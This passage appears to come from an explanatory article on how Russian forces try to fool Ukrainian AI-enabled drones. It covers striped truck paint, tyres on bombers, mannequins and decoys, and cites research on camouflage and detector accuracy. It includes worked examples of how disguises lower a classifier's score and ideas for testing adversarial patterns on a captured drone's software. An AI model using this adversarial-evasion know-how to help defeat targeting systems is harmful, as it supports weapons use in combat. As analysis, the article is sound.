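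### Why an unfamiliar object can escape a classifier

The box hid the Marines' bodies from the camera, although a box crossing the field would have made a human sentry suspicious. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, but they were out of distribution because the training pictures contained no people rolling along the ground.

A disguise usually lowers a classifier's score if it hides features that accompanied the label in training. Suppose a truck classifier adds 1.2 for dark green paint, 1.0 for a truck's outline and 1.0 for wheels, then subtracts 1.0. The total is 2.2, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.90. Stripes that hide the green lower the score to 0.73. If they also disguise the wheels, the score falls to 0.50.

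Now suppose the training pictures included trucks painted white for winter. Colour would then be a poor guide to the label, and the classifier might have learned to add only 0.3 for green and 1.9 for the outline. The same stripes on the body and wheels would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.71, still above a detection threshold of 0.5.

The painter therefore has to guess what the training pictures had in common. He doesn't need the classifier's weights, but without them he can't calculate how far its score will fall, or be sure it will fall at all.

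### Tyres on Russian bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with old tyres laid on their wings and fuselages. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, says his publication, TWZ, was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that use image matching.

A weapon of this kind compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the target. To disturb the comparison, the Russians had to know roughly what those pictures showed. They could easily guess, because the pictures had to show a bomber from above, and Russia could photograph its own bombers from the same angle.

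In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a talk about AI and data, saying that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of TWZ's theory. Moore's remark supports the claim that tyres can confuse such programs, but Moore gave no figures and did not describe a missile that had missed, and there is no published evidence that the tyres saved a bomber.

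Russia has tried related tricks at its bases. Newdick mentions ships in Crimea with shading that broke up their silhouettes, and RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines, which might draw missiles to empty concrete.

### Striped trucks

In spring 2026 Ukraine began attacking Russian trucks on roads up to 200 km behind the front. Its weapons included the Hornet, the American-made attack drone that Kuzyakin later claimed to have studied on a bench. Khomenko writes in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that on 30 May the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a Russian KamAZ truck with black-and-white stripes. Within days, photographs on social media showed KamAZ and Ural trucks in two patterns, roughly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covered nearly everything, including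 the wheels and tyres.

Journalists misleadingly called it "dazzle", after the paint used on British warships from 1917. A submarine officer had usually seen the ship already, and the paint was supposed to spoil his estimate of its speed, course and distance, which he needed to aim a torpedo. A truck classifier makes no such estimate, so the navy's experience is hardly evidence about the trucks.

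The painters had to guess that the drones used ordinary cameras, that a program searched the video, and that the program had learned from pictures of ordinary trucks. The last guess was safe, given what Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL. He said that forest green paint and the letter Z, which Russia has used to mark its vehicles, would be obvious cues. He also said that developers deliberately keep military detectors narrow so that a program trained on military buses doesn't flag school buses. But a narrow detector is more likely to miss a truck with an odd coat of paint.

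Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the paint may work better than many people realise because it pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. In July the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) repeated this argument.

### How much a disguise costs a detector

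No published test measures the effect of the Russian stripes, but *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports a similar test. The team trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the internet. Mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over the vehicle types, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 percent.

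The team also tried to repair the detector without training it on any real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. In one version, they drew evenly spaced black bars over copies of the training pictures. In another, they had an image-editing model add branches, nets or other camouflage to them. The table shows mean average precision in percent.

| Detector's training pictures | No camouflage | Foliage | Nets | Multi-spectral camouflage |
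|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| A quarter with black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| A quarter with camouflage added by the editor | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Half with camouflage added by an editor tuned on real examples | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Multi-spectral camouflage is a covering designed for several sensor bands. In an ordinary photograph, it changes the vehicle's surface but leaves most of its shape visible, as stripes do. It lowered the detector's score by about 11 points, far less than branches or nets, which hide the vehicle's edges. That figure is only a rough guide to the effect of stripes, because vivid black and white is stranger than any normal camouflage and could lower the score further.

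The test also makes camouflage look more protective than it would be on a road. Stein and colleagues used close-up pictures taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were easy to find but similar types were hard to tell apart. A drone that mistakes one kind of tank for another will probably still attack it.

### How long a pattern lasts

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. He told RFE/RL that Ukraine could retrain its classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and that Russia could then change the pattern, starting the cycle again. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology group, said the Russians were constantly testing new camouflage and that "we are continuously adapting too", but declined to give details.

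The Dutch results suggest that retraining may take fewer real pictures than Humphreys thinks. With no real examples, the untuned editor recovered 13 of the 30 points that the detector had lost to camouflage overall. It made the detector slightly worse on multi-spectral camouflage, apparently because it had seldom seen any. But when the team tuned the editor on 14 real pictures of multi-spectral camouflage, the detector ended up 4.4 points better than before. The Ukrainians could probably have found 14 pictures of striped trucks on social media and in their own drone footage by the middle of June.

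Despite that gain, the same detector did worse on foliage and nets than the one trained with the untuned editor. Stein and colleagues also tested only one type of detector. In RAND's radar test, retraining fixed the detector almost completely, but the disguise never varied.

Russia can vary its paint cheaply. Newdick doubts that programmers could easily keep up with an endless supply of patterns, and cites Moore's concern that they might spend a lot of time for little gain. This concern applies mainly if they train the classifier on each pattern separately. They could instead train it on trucks with thousands of random patterns, so that it relies on shape, which paint doesn't change. The black bars were a crude attempt at this. They helped against foliage and nets but not against multi-spectral camouflage, so training on random patterns isn't certain to work.

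A program retrained too heavily on one pattern may also begin to flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian van or a design on a building. The Canadian researcher Branka Marijan describes this risk in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana.

### The operator, the thermal camera and the mark

A person sees a striped truck at once, so the paint can help only where software scans the image before a person sees it. According to RFE/RL, a Hornet's operator selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises the strike. Once the operator has chosen a truck, the drone has to follow it but doesn't need to recognise it as a truck, and bold stripes may make it easier to follow.

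The paint might still protect a truck during the search if one operator supervises several drones. Suppose the program flags 90 percent of plain trucks and 50 percent of striped ones, while an operator watching the video notices 50 percent of plain trucks and 90 percent of striped ones, independently of the program. If he watches one drone all the time, he and the program together find 95 percent of both kinds, so the stripes give no protection. If he divides his time equally among five drones, they find 91 percent of the plain trucks but only 59 percent of the striped ones.

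A thermal camera records heat, so a running engine and warm tyres look much the same in its image with or without painted stripes. Marijan says that Ukrainian drones reportedly use both ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the paint would do very little if the thermal camera came first. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, adds that the result would depend on how the drone combines the two and on whether the paint changes the heat the truck gives off. White paint absorbs less sunlight than dark green, so the stripes might show faintly on a hot day, but they wouldn't hide the engine.

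Newdick also points out that Ukraine could teach its drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This objection is particularly strong on the roads behind the front, where military trucks drive among civilian ones. Stripes identify a truck as military, which an operator would otherwise have to work out.

Another Russian disguise avoids this problem. United24 Media reported that after the stripes appeared, the Russian military began to disguise supply trucks as civilian vehicles. These trucks resemble training pictures labeled as civilian vehicles, so they are not out of distribution, and they may deceive the operator and the thermal camera as well as the program. The disguise also endangers real civilian drivers, whom operators may start to suspect.

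### Did the paint save any trucks?

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not hinder his crews. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no numbers, only a few days had passed since the first photographs, and a commander in his position would hardly have admitted that the paint worked. A Russian military blogger's doubts are stronger evidence because they go against his own side's interest. He thought the stripes were unlikely to affect modern algorithms, though he added that only combat would show whether they did.

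Later figures don't show whether the paint helped. Euromaidan Press' *Russia bet 50 vehicles that the drones would miss* reports that the mapper Clément Molin, counting strikes in official videos, found 600 Russian trucks damaged or destroyed in June and another 240 in the first week of July, a rise from 20 a day to 34. The paint evidently did not stop the strikes, but Ukraine was also flying more drones, and the published totals don't separate striped trucks from plain ones.

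Such a comparison would be possible in principle. Suppose 5 percent of the trucks on these roads had stripes. If the paint made no difference, about 30 of the 600 trucks in June would have been striped. If it halved the risk, about 15 would have been, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain that gap. But outsiders don't know what share of the trucks Russia painted, and Ukrainian units may be especially keen to publish videos of striped trucks burning.

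Russia is better placed to find out whether the paint works. It knows which trucks it painted and which ones came back, and it has to send them down those roads anyway. Comparing a set of paint schemes would take a few hundred exposures, which would not take long at this rate of attack. Russia would still have to compare trucks on the same roads at the same hours. It has published no results.

### Mannequins by the road

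Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (8 November 2026) described mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied territory. They imitate mobile fire teams, the small groups that Russia posts to shoot down drones. Analysts at the Telegram channel that published the footage thought the mannequins were probably there to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. Neither they nor Militarnyi reported that a drone had attacked a mannequin.

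A mannequin, unlike a striped truck, must look as much as possible like the people in the training pictures. Its makers can copy a real fire team without knowing the model's weights. But they need to know which sensor the enemy uses, because an unheated mannequin would be a poor decoy for a thermal camera.

The mannequins could just as well be meant to fool people. In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported dummy launchers in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden. Those dummies were meant to fool the drones' operators.

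Édouard Maurin, who served on the Ukrainian side at Pokrovsk and later founded the decoy developer Fog Defence, has seen deception work on people. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls that on the night of 5 January 2025 his command post didn't know who held a certain trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he pretended on the radio to be inside it and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, to check the trench. He got feedback almost at once because he could watch the soldiers react.

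Maurin, who sells decoys, argues that armies should now aim such tricks at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a new decoy to have its best chance when the enemy first sees it, before the enemy has trained a system on confirmed examples. He also hypothesizes that a decoy the system rejects might still take up some of an analyst's attention.

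Maurin's strongest example of decoys that pay for themselves is their use against radar. Along with its armed drones, Russia sends cheap unarmed ones that carry a lens to strengthen their radar echo. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Ukraine responded partly with interceptor drones that cost $2,500 each, so it can afford to shoot at a drone without knowing whether it is a decoy.

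### Computed patterns in combat

There appears to be no public record of an army using a computed adversarial pattern in combat. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a Fraunhofer paper, calls such camouflage a "potential capability" and offers its own patterns as a tool for testing one's own detectors. The reports on the Russian trucks describe white paint over the normal dark colour and do not mention computation.

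A photograph can't rule out a computed design, since the Fraunhofer patterns show that one can look like ordinary camouflage. An army with a pattern that worked would also have good reason to keep it secret, as the British did with their foil strips. If Kuzyakin's engineers did run a captured Hornet's computer, they could have tested striped trucks on its own program and kept the patterns that scored lowest, but nothing published connects his work with the paint.
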